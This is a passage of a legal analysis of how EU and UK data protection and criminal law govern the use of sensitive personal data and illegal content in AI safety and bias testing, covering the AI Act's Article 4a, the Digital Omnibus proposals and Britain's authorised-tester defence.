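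The law behind the research exception differs between EU countries. Germany allows researchers to use sensitive data without consent if their interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. The Netherlands allows this only if the research serves a general interest and asking for consent is impossible or disproportionately difficult. A company that tests one chatbot across Europe may therefore have to satisfy several sets of rules.

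Britain has a single research condition, which requires the research to be in the public interest. The ICO's example is a university researcher who labels photographs by race to test whether facial recognition works equally well on everyone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirmed that commercial work can count as scientific research. Privacy Laws & Business (2026) reported in July that the ICO had since drafted new guidance on the amended rules. As under paragraph 8, researchers generally may not use the data to make decisions about the people concerned, or in a way that causes them substantial damage or distress. This condition is probably the most promising route in Britain for the self-harm study.

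The public health exception, Article 9(2)(i), also depends on a law with safeguards. Suicide is a public health problem, but the examples in the article are cross-border threats to health and the safety of health care, medicines and medical devices. If a company sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression, the rules on medical devices require it to monitor the product's safety, and those rules might count as the necessary law. They do not apply to a general-purpose chatbot merely because some users ask it about depression. The British version is looser, but a health professional or someone with a legal duty of confidentiality must carry out the work. A chatbot company might argue that it owes its users such a duty, but it would still have to show that its test serves public health and not just its product.

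Tests for help with biological weapons fit the purpose of the public health exception better than most, but they rarely need personal data.

### Did testing for discrimination need a new exception?

Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius of Radboud University examined the same gap for discrimination testing in a 2023 article, *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*. Van Bekkum reprinted it in his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine an employer who uses AI to choose among job applicants and wants to know whether it rejects people of a certain ethnicity. They conclude that in most circumstances the GDPR does not allow the employer to use the data needed to find out.

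They reach this conclusion by examining each exception. Consent usually fails because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. The employer could ask the rejected candidates after filling the post, but if too many refused, the sample would not be representative. The exception for employment law requires a law that specifically permits such use, and the researchers knew of none for auditing AI. The exception for legal claims covers an actual or imminent dispute, not a general wish to avoid being sued.

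Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the two remaining exceptions, for substantial public interest and for research, as allowing organisations to use sensitive data only if lawmakers pass a law permitting it. The only member state they knew of that had passed such a law for discrimination testing was Britain, which had since left the EU. In 2013, while the GDPR was still a draft, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights recommended that it expressly allow the collection of sensitive data to combat discrimination, but the EU did not follow the advice.

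Some specialists in discrimination law took the opposite view. One wrote of a need to "myth bust" the idea that data protection law prevents organisations from collecting equality data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that they found no detailed argument for this position. They do mention a Finnish law that requires authorities, employers and schools to assess equality in their work, but could not say whether it was meant for auditing AI. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) is closer to their view. It says the conditions for using sensitive data will rarely be met in recruitment, which may be a problem where the data are strictly necessary to detect discrimination.

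The paper's argument is weakest on research. It states that no national law in the EU provided an exception for fighting discrimination, but the German and Dutch research laws are not confined to particular subjects. A university that audited a recruitment system as a scientific study might have been able to rely on them. An ordinary employer who wanted to check its own software every year could not have done so, so the paper's main conclusion still holds. The AI Act's bias exception has since filled the gap for bias testing, but the paper's reasoning still applies to tests for other harms.

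Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius were undecided on the separate question of whether lawmakers should create an exception. In their short summary, *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, they recall that one of them would favour an exception, sleep on it, and then call the other to say that the risks were too high.

Their main argument for an exception is that organisations could find and correct unintended discrimination, and that regulators and independent researchers could also check the systems if the organisation shared its data. They find a second argument, that public trust would increase if people knew about the testing, weak. They are also unconvinced by the opposing argument that people would trust an organisation more if it never collected their sensitive data.

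The first objection to an exception is that merely storing personal data can interfere with a person's rights, as both the CJEU and the European Court of Human Rights accept. Many people would dislike such storage even if nobody looked at the data. Stored data can also leak, or gradually come to be used for new purposes, which is known as function creep. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) gives the examples of a company that uses records of sexual orientation for personalised marketing and of police who demand access. The 2023 article adds that the Nazis could easily find Jewish people in the occupied Netherlands because the population register recorded religion.

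Organisations might also use discrimination testing as a pretext for collecting large amounts of sensitive data, which would most expose the minorities the tests are supposed to protect. This risk is a strong reason to limit an exception, and perhaps to keep the data away from the organisation being tested. It is a weaker reason to have no exception, because without the data the same minorities may suffer discrimination that nobody can measure.

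The last objection was that methods for testing and correcting AI were still immature. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite interview studies from 2019 and 2021 in which practitioners complained of inaccurate data and did not always know which groups to compare, but they expected the objection to weaken as methods improved. The Dutch student-grant audit is some evidence that it has. The objection was also partly circular, since researchers cannot easily improve methods for measuring discrimination without data on the groups concerned.

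The paper called for limits on any new exception. It could apply only to AI systems that pose a serious risk of discrimination, and only where the data are necessary. The paper criticised the first draft of the AI Act's exception for apparently leaving each provider to choose its own safeguards. It also suggested that a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, could hold the data, or that a regulator could appoint reliable researchers to use them, but expressed doubt that this would be practical or affordable. A year later, Statistics Netherlands played a similar role for a public agency in the student-grant audit.

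## The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

Article 4a of the AI Act lets organisations use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI, under six conditions. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius could not find a law of this kind in the EU in 2023. The article has been in force since 27 July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the Act.

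Paragraph 1 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These are, roughly, AI systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and systems for certain uses, including recruitment, education, policing and migration. Article 10(2) of the Act will require these providers to examine training and testing data for possible biases and to act against any they find. Paragraph 1 lets them use sensitive data for this work, but only as far as strictly necessary.

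Paragraph 2 extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. It covers both a company that provides a general-purpose chatbot and a hospital that uses it. These organisations may use sensitive data to look only for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The same six conditions apply. The paragraph creates no duty to test, so a company that never looks for bias in its chatbot does not break Article 4a.

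### Strict necessity and the six conditions

Processing is strictly necessary only if no less intrusive data or means could achieve the aim effectively. Van Bekkum traces this standard to the CJEU's case law on data protection, including a 2010 ruling that rejected a measure because the lawmaker could have chosen a less intrusive one that still worked. He concludes that a provider must define precisely which bias it is looking for and how the sensitive data will help remove it. It should also use a sample if a sample is enough. A company whose test needs about 680 people from each group could hardly justify recording the ethnicity of a million users.

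Condition (a) rules out sensitive data if the tester can test for bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The substitute need not be as good as the real data, and the Act does not specify how much accuracy a tester must give up. In the Dutch student-grant audit, rounded totals from Statistics Netherlands were enough to measure the bias. An agency that can get such totals therefore probably could not use Article 4a to collect its clients' ethnicity itself. A chatbot company has no such source, so it would have a better case for using sensitive data.

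Condition (b) requires technical limits on reusing the data, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. The company has to build the limits on reuse into its systems, for instance by letting the test software read the ethnicity labels while blocking anyone from exporting them. A rule in the staff handbook against using ethnicity data for marketing would not be enough.

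Under condition (c), only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and the company must control and document their access. A log of who opened which record can later show that an employee looked up a neighbour, but the condition does not expressly require anyone to read the log.

Condition (d) forbids the company to transmit the data or let other parties access them. The company may still receive data, and van Bekkum thinks a provider may obtain them from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a statistics office. But the condition can prevent those who find a bias from sharing the data with those who could fix it. For example, a hospital might discover that its chatbot gives worse answers to patients of Turkish origin. It may tell the software firm the error rates but may not send the patients' conversations, which could show what went wrong. The condition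 also makes it hard to involve outside auditors.

Under condition (e), the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The company sets this period itself, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. If the test finds no bias, only the time limit applies. If the company has used the data to retrain a model, the model may still contain memorised records after the company deletes the data.

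Condition (f) requires the company to explain in its GDPR records why it strictly needed sensitive data to detect and correct the bias, and why other data would not have worked. A data protection authority can ask to see these records, but the company does not have to publish them. Article 4a does not require the company to get approval before it uses the data.

### How the exception came about

The original AI Act of June 2024 had a narrower exception in Article 10(5), which only providers of high-risk systems could use. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation deleted it six days earlier.

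Van Bekkum analysed Article 10(5) before the amendment and found that one of its main weaknesses was that it excluded deployers. For example, a Greek company might develop a recruitment system and rent it to an employer in the Netherlands. Whether the system discriminates there depends partly on who applies and how the employer uses the scores, and the Greek company may know neither. The employer knows both, but Article 10(5) would not have let it use sensitive data to test the system.

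His other example is the Dutch dating app Breeze, which recommended people partly based on likes from similar users. This can disadvantage members of ethnic minorities, particularly if few of them use the app. In September 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Breeze was allowed, and even required, to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not on the Act's high-risk list, so Article 10(5) would not have given Breeze access to the data it needed to do this properly.

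The European Commission proposed Article 4a on 19 November 2025 as part of its "Digital Omnibus on AI", a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The proposal extended the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. It also loosened the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" in paragraph 1 and "necessary and proportionate" in paragraph 2.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* supports the extension in principle, for two reasons. First, a bias that nobody finds before release can harm everyone on whom the system is later used, which may be far more people than a test would involve. Second, no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might seriously harm people.

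The two authorities objected to the looser standard. To prevent abuse, they wanted strict necessity to apply to everyone and the exception for systems that are not high-risk to cover only biases whose likely effects are "sufficiently serious". They also asked for examples of such systems and a clear statement of whether the companies concerned would have a duty to test.

| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Article 4a, July 2026 |
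|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
| Standard | Strictly necessary | Necessary, or necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |
| Duty to look for bias | Yes | Unclear outside high-risk systems | Only for providers of high-risk systems |

Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 that restored the strict necessity requirement. They also specified in paragraph 2 which biases count and stated that the paragraph creates no duty. Recital 9 gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences and could shut some groups out of public services.

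They did not adopt the "sufficiently serious" threshold. Paragraph 2 requires a bias to be "likely to affect" health and safety, for example, but sets no minimum size for the effect. The strict necessity requirement should still exclude trivial cases, since a company can hardly need thousands of people's medical details to correct a slight difference in tone. However, the company makes this judgement first, and a regulator may never review it.

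Restoring the word "strictly" may have changed less than one would expect from the dispute over it. The CJEU generally allows limits on the right to data protection only where they are strictly necessary, so it might have read the looser wording the same way. The explicit standard mainly affects companies, which will have to justify their use of sensitive data in writing long before any case reaches a court.

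### Civil liberties groups' objections

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, joined Amnesty International, Access Now and others in opposing the whole amending regulation. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), written shortly before the final votes, argues that Article 4a could make the use of sensitive data a normal part of AI development when it should be exceptional. EDRi thinks this is more likely if the EU also adopts the separate proposals to amend the GDPR.

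The paper also criticises the reliance on pseudonymisation, because detailed records can identify people even without their names, and advanced AI tools have made it easier to match them to individuals. This criticism applies well to chatbot conversations. But condition (b) requires state-of-the-art privacy measures, and pseudonymisation is only one of them, so a company that only replaced users' names with numbers would probably not meet it.

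EDRi's third objection is that regulators have fewer ways of noticing that a company is misusing sensitive data when its system is outside the high-risk category, because most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to such systems. The GDPR partly answers this by allowing data protection authorities to investigate any company. But they need some reason to look, and Article 4a does not require a company to tell anyone when it begins a test. Requiring a short notice to the authority would have met much of this objection with little extra work.

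These arguments mostly support stronger safeguards, although EDRi urged the Parliament to reject the regulation. None of them shows that bias can be tested for without sensitive data.

### A new exception or an application of the GDPR?

Lawyers can describe Article 4a either as a separate exception or as one use of the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, Article 9(2)(g). Van Bekkum calls the earlier Article 10(5) an exception for the sake of convenience, but accepts that, strictly speaking, it implements Article 9(2)(g). Recital 9 of the amending regulation supports the second description, because it states that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest and presents the safeguards as a way of complying with Article 9(2)(g).

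A company that meets the six conditions must still comply with the GDPR, because Article 4a applies "in addition to" it. The company must therefore inform people about the processing and respect their other rights. The EDPB and EDPS also conclude that data protection authorities are the main supervisors of this processing, not the regulators that enforce the rest of the AI Act.

The company still needs a lawful basis under Article 6. Recital 9 calls Article 4a a "legal basis", but that appears to mean only that it lifts the ban on sensitive data. Van Bekkum thinks the most plausible lawful basis for providers of high-risk systems is their legal obligation to examine their data for bias. The amending regulation postponed that obligation to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The exception already applies so that providers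 can prepare, but they will probably need a different lawful basis until those dates.

Companies that rely on paragraph 2 have no such obligation, so they will usually have to use legitimate interests as their legal basis. Preventing discrimination qualifies as a legitimate interest, but people have a right to object to the processing. If many members of a minority object, those who remain may no longer be representative. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so they would have to show that the test is part of a public task.

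### What counts as bias

Neither the AI Act nor its recitals define bias. Van Bekkum shows how broad the term can be with examples such as a calculation error in a German state election, training data in which men outnumber women, and a dating app with few users from some ethnic groups.

To a statistician, bias is any systematic error in one direction. A chatbot that always understates the danger of an overdose would be biased in this sense even if it misled everyone equally. Two details of the law support this broad reading. Paragraph 2 lists biases that affect health and safety separately from those that lead to discrimination, and Recital 9 refers to the adverse effects of biases, "including discrimination", which implies that biases can have other adverse effects.

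The narrower reading, that bias means a difference between groups of people, is more likely to prevail. Recital 9's only example concerns groups that lose access to public services. Recital 37 of the same regulation lists bias next to unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack, as if these were separate problems. The CJEU also interprets exceptions to the ban strictly. The reference to health and safety still has a purpose on this reading, because a program that overlooks skin cancer more often on dark skin endangers people's health, whether or not a court would call it unlawful discrimination.

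The AI Act is also unclear about where a company may look for bias. According to van Bekkum, Article 10(5) covered only biases in the data sets used to develop a system, not those that arise from the model itself or from the way people use it. Paragraph 1 of Article 4a keeps the link to those data sets, but paragraph 2 does not mention them. If van Bekkum is right, an employer may test the actual decisions of its recruitment software, while the software's provider may examine only the data behind it. That would be odd, since the provider has the stricter duties. A court could avoid this result by treating the system's answers to test data as part of examining that data.

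The European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, which may settle some of these questions. An EDPB official said at a 2026 conference that the guidelines would cover bias detection, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. IAPP expected a first draft soon and thought the final version could follow by the end of the year.

### Deletion and repeated testing

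Developers update chatbots often, and a bias that one update removes can return with the next. A developer would therefore like to keep a set of sensitive data and run the same test on every version. Van Bekkum argues that lawmakers deliberately excluded such monitoring from Article 10(5) so that nobody would process sensitive data continuously.

Article 4a makes a complete ban on testing after release hard to defend. Deployers normally use a system only once it is finished, so the permission would be of little use to them if it ended then. Paragraph 2 also emphasises systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, if software sends more police to one neighbourhood, the officers will record more crime there, and the software may then send even more police. Such a loop usually develops only once the system is in use.

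A company can meet the deletion condition and still repeat its tests after updates if it treats each test as a separate project, with its own suspected bias, sample and end date. It would have to collect new data for the next test if it had already corrected the earlier bias and deleted the old data. It could keep the overall error rates, because totals for large groups are not personal data.

This arrangement shortens how long each person's data are at risk but increases the number of people involved. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every month and compares two groups of 680 users each time. With new samples each month, it would collect sensitive data on up to 16,320 people a year, compared with 1,360 if it kept the same panel. A panel of volunteers who have given explicit consent would avoid the repeated collection, because the company would not need Article 4a for them, but volunteers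 may differ from other users.

### Three cases

Suppose a company suspects that its general-purpose chatbot gives worse medical advice to users of Moroccan origin. Paragraph 2 covers a test for this, because such a difference between groups is likely to affect people's health. The company should first test the chatbot with invented patients who have different names and ways of writing. If that does not show whether the advice is worse, for instance because real patients describe their symptoms in ways the testers did not foresee, the company may use the ethnicity and medical questions of a sample of real users.

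The company would still have to find out which users belong to the group. The exception allows it to process ethnicity data but does not require users to provide them. The company must also keep the data in-house and delete them after correcting the problem. If it sells the chatbot as a medical device, the system may be high-risk, and paragraph 1 would apply instead.

If the chatbot responds dangerously to everyone who mentions suicide, whatever their origin, Article 4a probably does not cover the test, because the failure, though serious, is not a difference between groups. The company could argue, as under paragraph 8 of the British Schedule 1, that suicidal users are a group defined by their health, but the comparison is strained because other users do not ask for the same kind of help. The company could also rely on the broad, statistical meaning of bias, but a court might reject that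 reading.

Oddly, this means a company may use sensitive data to find out whether its chatbot fails suicidal Muslims more often than other suicidal users, but not to find out how often it fails suicidal users overall. By making the permitted comparison, the company will learn the failure rate for each group and so, in effect, the overall rate. Article 4a does not require it to ignore a dangerous overall rate found this way. But if the comparison between religions were only a pretext, the processing would not be strictly necessary to detect bias.

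**A leaked diagnosis.** The third case is a model that reproduces a real person's diagnosis from its training data. This violates the person's fundamental right to privacy, but paragraph 2 covers harm to fundamental rights only if a bias causes it. The model would have to leak one group's records more often than another's, and few developers who look for leaks check for that difference. Unless the people concerned consent, a search for leaked diagnoses would therefore need a different exception.

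### The duty to test in Article 55

The AI Act requires some companies to investigate the kinds of harm that Article 4a leaves out. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (red teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and document and report serious incidents.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's annotated copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act's broad definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread widely. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Help with a biological weapon fits easily. Bad answers to suicidal users fit less well because a much weaker chatbot can give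 them too. A provider could still argue that only an advanced model is persuasive enough to keep a vulnerable person talking for months.

The duty to report serious incidents does not depend on this argument in the same way. A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system caused, even indirectly. If a man kills himself after long conversations with a chatbot, the provider may have to establish what the chatbot told him. Those conversations will contain information about his mental health and perhaps his family's. The GDPR does not protect the data of dead people, but it does protect anything he wrote about his wife's depression.

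Article 55 of the AI Act imposes legal obligations that can provide a lawful basis for processing data under Article 6 of the GDPR, but it does not lift the ban on using sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR. Article 4a of the AI Act lifts that ban for companies that test for bias, but it gives many of them no legal obligation to use as a lawful basis.

| Type of testing | Duty to test in the AI Act | Permission to use sensitive data |
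|---|---|---|
| Bias in high-risk systems, by the provider | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, Article 4a(1) |
| Bias in other systems and models, or by deployers | No general duty | Yes, Article 4a(2) |
| Systemic risks other than bias, by the model's provider | Yes, Article 55 | No |

Article 2(7) of the Act makes it difficult for a provider to argue that the duty to test in Article 55 implies permission to use whatever data the test requires. It states that the Act does not affect the GDPR, and makes a reservation only for Articles 4a and 59. Article 59 concerns the reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes for developing and testing AI for a limited time under an authority's supervision.

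In 2026, the European Parliament and Council widened the exception for bias and, in the same regulation, banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Recital 12 suggests that providers might track and report misuse of their image generators, but only "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". The lawmakers could have added an exception for searching users' requests, but they did not.

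The mismatch matters mainly for tests and investigations that need real conversations. Article 4a sets out what the provider must do to use them lawfully in a test of bias, but for the other risks that Article 55 covers, the provider must rely on the GDPR's general exceptions or national law.

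## Proposed permissions for AI development in general

Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data only to find and correct bias. A law can also let anyone who develops AI use certain data, whatever the AI is for. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two such permissions as changes to the GDPR. They are in the data part of its Digital Omnibus, which lawmakers are handling separately from the amendments that produced Article 4a, and neither is law yet.

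An employer that relies on paragraph 8 of the British Schedule 1 must show that it is comparing groups of people to promote equality, but it may use any technology. A company that relies on a general permission for AI has to show only that it is developing or operating AI, which OpenAI could say of nearly everything it does. Such a permission can prevent abuse only through its conditions, because its purpose excludes almost nothing. Article 4a limits both the technology and the purpose, since it covers only AI and only bias.

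### Legitimate interests as the lawful basis

Article 88c, now Article 88bis in the Council's text, would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests under Article 6, without asking for consent. A February discussion note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), lists the safeguards that the Commission attached, including greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. This right would let people keep their data out of an AI model simply by asking, whereas the GDPR's ordinary right to object, in Article 21, requires them to give reasons relating to their own situation and allows the company to refuse if it has compelling grounds.

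This article would help safety testers. Under the Commission's preamble, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft of 21 May, companies should consider whether their use of the data benefits society, for example by removing bias or aiming for "accurate and safe outputs". This would strengthen the case of a company that tests for bias under Article 4a(2), and would equally help one that tests for other harms.

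The proposed Article 88c would bring a modest benefit, because data protection authorities already accept that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests. More importantly, it would not lift the ban on using sensitive data. Under the CJEU's Meta judgment, a single sensitive item can bring a whole collection under the ban, so Article 88c would achieve little for large collections without a matching exception in Article 9.

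### Sensitive data left in by accident

Article 9(2)(k) would be that exception, the eleventh on the GDPR's list. It covers "incidental and residual" processing of sensitive data in developing and operating AI. The company must not have set out to collect the data, and the data must have remained despite its efforts to keep them out. The May draft attaches these duties in a new Article 9(5):

- The company must take technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting sensitive data.
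- If it nevertheless finds such data in a training or test set, or in the model itself, it must erase them.
- If erasing them is impossible or would take a manifestly disproportionate effort, it must keep them out of the model's outputs, away from third parties and out of any further use.
- It must regularly check that these measures work, and document the results.

The third duty is mainly for data that a model has memorised, which a developer may be unable to remove without rebuilding the model. According to KIberblick, the text that the member states agreed in October sets out the same sequence, in which the data must be deleted or, failing that, kept from outputs and third parties.

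Developers want the exception because filters miss some sensitive data. If a company collects a billion web pages, 1% of which contain sensitive data, and its filter catches 95% of those, half a million pages with sensitive data will remain. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that a strict reading of the current ban would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

Spain wanted the law to be more specific. In the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), it suggested that the law name possible measures, such as automated filters and sample checks, and require every company using the exception to assess the risks to people's data first. The May draft includes regular checks much like those Spain proposed, but not the compulsory assessment.

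### Would the exception cover safety testing?

Article 9(2)(k) does not cover tests that look for sensitive data on purpose. According to the preamble of the May draft, the exception does not apply if a company needs sensitive data for its purpose. The company must then rely on one of the ten existing exceptions or on another EU law, such as Article 4a for bias. The new exception would therefore not help a developer that wants to examine how its chatbot responds to suicidal users.

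A search of conversation logs for fraud has a better chance of being allowed, because the company can find fraudsters without knowing about anyone's illness or religion. The same is true of some counts in OpenAI's study that replayed old conversations with a newer model. Researchers do not need sensitive data to count false claims about tool use, but they do need it to study replies to people in a mental health crisis. A company might therefore be allowed to search a set of conversations for one kind of failure but not for another.

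However, the May draft would rule out even searching for fraud. Its preamble excludes sensitive data that a company collects "through prompts" while people use the AI system, and conversation logs consist largely of the prompts users type. The exclusion is in the preamble, not the article itself, and negotiators could still drop it. If they keep it, the exception will be useful mainly for data from the web and other outside sources.

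Without that sentence, a company would still have to explain how the data were incidental. The May draft describes sensitive data that the company "did not initially envisage" processing. A chatbot company could hardly claim that it did not envisage processing data about its users' illnesses, so it would have to argue that "incidental" means unnecessary for the search rather than unexpected.

The duty to avoid sensitive data could also make a test less accurate. Suppose that 10% of conversations contain sensitive data, and that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of these but in only 0.1% of the rest. The true overall rate is then 0.19%. A company that filtered out the sensitive conversations would measure 0.1%, about half the true rate. Filtering matters less in training, where a developer can often replace a deleted page with a similar one.

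Tests for leakage of memorised data fit the exception best. Under Article 9(5), a company must keep leftover diagnoses out of its model's outputs and regularly check that it has succeeded, which it can hardly do without trying to extract some. A court would therefore probably allow these tests, even though they look for sensitive data on purpose. The company would have to run them itself, because it may not give the leftover data to an outside tester.

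### Should the GDPR single out AI?

The GDPR applies the same rules to every technology, and several governments want to keep it that way. Latvia told the Council of the EU in March that an exception for "a single technological domain" could undermine this principle and fragment the law. A company that collects web pages to compile a dictionary picks up sensitive data by accident just as an AI developer does, but Article 9(2)(k) would help only the developer. The exception would also give companies a reason to add an AI component to a project or describe existing software as AI.

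This objection also applies to Article 4a. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat and one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, warned in January that an exception for bias detection would end the GDPR's technological neutrality. The EU adopted the exception anyway. Lawmakers could address Latvia's objection by extending Article 9(2)(k) to everyone who collects sensitive data by accident, but that would widen the exception far beyond AI.

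Since 2020, South Korea's data protection law has allowed organisations to use pseudonymised data without consent, whatever the technology, for statistics, archiving in the public interest and scientific research, including commercial research. This suits a test that measures a failure rate, but not a search for individual fraudsters, because the law forbids using the data to identify anyone. In January 2026, Japan's data protection regulator proposed letting companies collect, without consent, sensitive data that are already public, if they use the data only for statistics or similar general results. AI development can qualify, but the proposal would do little for tests on private conversations.

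Barczentewicz (2026) defends the EU proposals in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, an article on the blog Truth on the Market. He argues that lawmakers should settle questions the EDPB has left open, and that developers who train AI on the web cannot avoid collecting some sensitive data. He finds it striking that the EU has given a firm legal footing to the deliberate use of such data for bias detection, which is fairly rare, while the legality of their accidental presence in training data, which is universal, remains in dispute.

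That contrast makes some sense, because a company that tests for bias has to define its purpose and show that it strictly needs the data, whereas a developer that collects much of the web can't do either for any particular item. But Barczentewicz is right that a ban does little to protect people if every large developer breaks it. Article 9(2)(k) would at least replace the ban with duties that a regulator could enforce.

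In their Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted on 10 February, the EDPB and EDPS saw no need for the article on legitimate interests, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If lawmakers kept the article, the two bodies wanted clearer rules on how companies should weigh the interests at stake, on the right to object and on transparency. They also asked lawmakers to clarify the scope of the exception for leftover sensitive data. The Council of the EU's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presents the limit to "incidental and residual" processing as consistent with their opinion.

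The harshest criticism is in noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the member states agreed their text. The privacy group, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls Article 88bis "digital expropriation". It argues that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail over those of the public, including people who have never used their products or who posted on social media decades ago. It adds that the article's safeguards already apply to all personal data.

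KIberblick, by contrast, thinks companies would still have to weigh their interests against other people's. This seems the better reading, because the article refers to the GDPR provision that contains this balancing test. But noyb's concern has some support from Cyprus, which chaired the Council's negotiations in the first half of 2026. In a June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), Cyprus warned that such an article might prejudge the outcome of the test in individual cases. For sensitive data, noyb's claim that companies could do "basically anything" goes too far, since they would still need an exception under Article 9.

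### The Council's mandate and the Parliament

Cyprus removed Article 88c in April. Its reasons included Latvia's point about neutrality, the risk of favouring one lawful basis over the others, and the technical difficulty of honouring an unconditional right to object after a model has been trained. By May only a recital on legitimate interests remained. Ireland took over the chair in July and restored the article, as *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported shortly before the decisive meetings.

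| | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council mandate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI | Article 88c | Preamble only | Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Unconditional | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Exception for leftover sensitive data | Residual data | Incidental and residual data | Incidental and residual data |

In June, Barczentewicz described the Commission's proposal as a bargain in which developers would get a clearer lawful basis and the public would get an unconditional right to object. The Council's mandate gives developers the clearer basis but leaves the public with the ordinary right to object.

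*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors discussed the text on 7 October without adopting it and agreed a revised version on 21 October. According to noyb, Germany supported the text, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

Rudl is probably right, because he gives some of Germany's reasons and his account fits a statement that Austria issued on 8 October, APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), which rejected the compromise then under discussion. Germany's known complaints concerned trade secrets, cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, and Ströbele Romero describes it as the country pressing hardest for further changes to the GDPR, so its vote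 does not imply that it opposed the AI permissions. Estonia, by contrast, had objected to the permission for AI training itself, as had Bulgaria and Latvia.

Talks on a final text cannot begin until the Parliament has adopted its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Kaljurand and her fellow negotiator, the Finnish conservative Aura Salla, have more than 1,500 amendments to work through, and they disagree about the proposal's aim. Kaljurand has said she will not compromise on data protection. Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

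## Britain's legal defence for authorised testers of illegal content

In 2026 Britain legislated for a permission specifically for testing whether AI can produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or intimate images of adults who have not consented. The main obstacle to these tests is criminal law, not data protection law. Making or possessing an indecent image of a child is a crime in Britain even if the image is computer-generated, so a tester may commit an offence by discovering that a model's safeguards don't work.

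The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 lets ministers make regulations creating a defence for testers they authorise. It protects no one until those regulations are made, and ministers do not appear to have made them as of early December 2026.

### Why testers wanted a defence

Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, set out the government's case in a letter to his opposition counterpart, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). He wrote that the law either blocked companies from testing for illegal material or exposed them to significant legal risk. They therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed, or check that a repair had worked. Most had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling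 AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

"Significant legal risk" is probably the more accurate description. British law already excuses someone who proves that making an indecent image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that its tests prevent crime, but it would make that argument in court, after prosecutors had charged its staff with a child abuse offence. Few companies would accept that risk for a routine test.

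The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, supported the change. It points out in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that a tester could break the law by inadvertently creating such an image.

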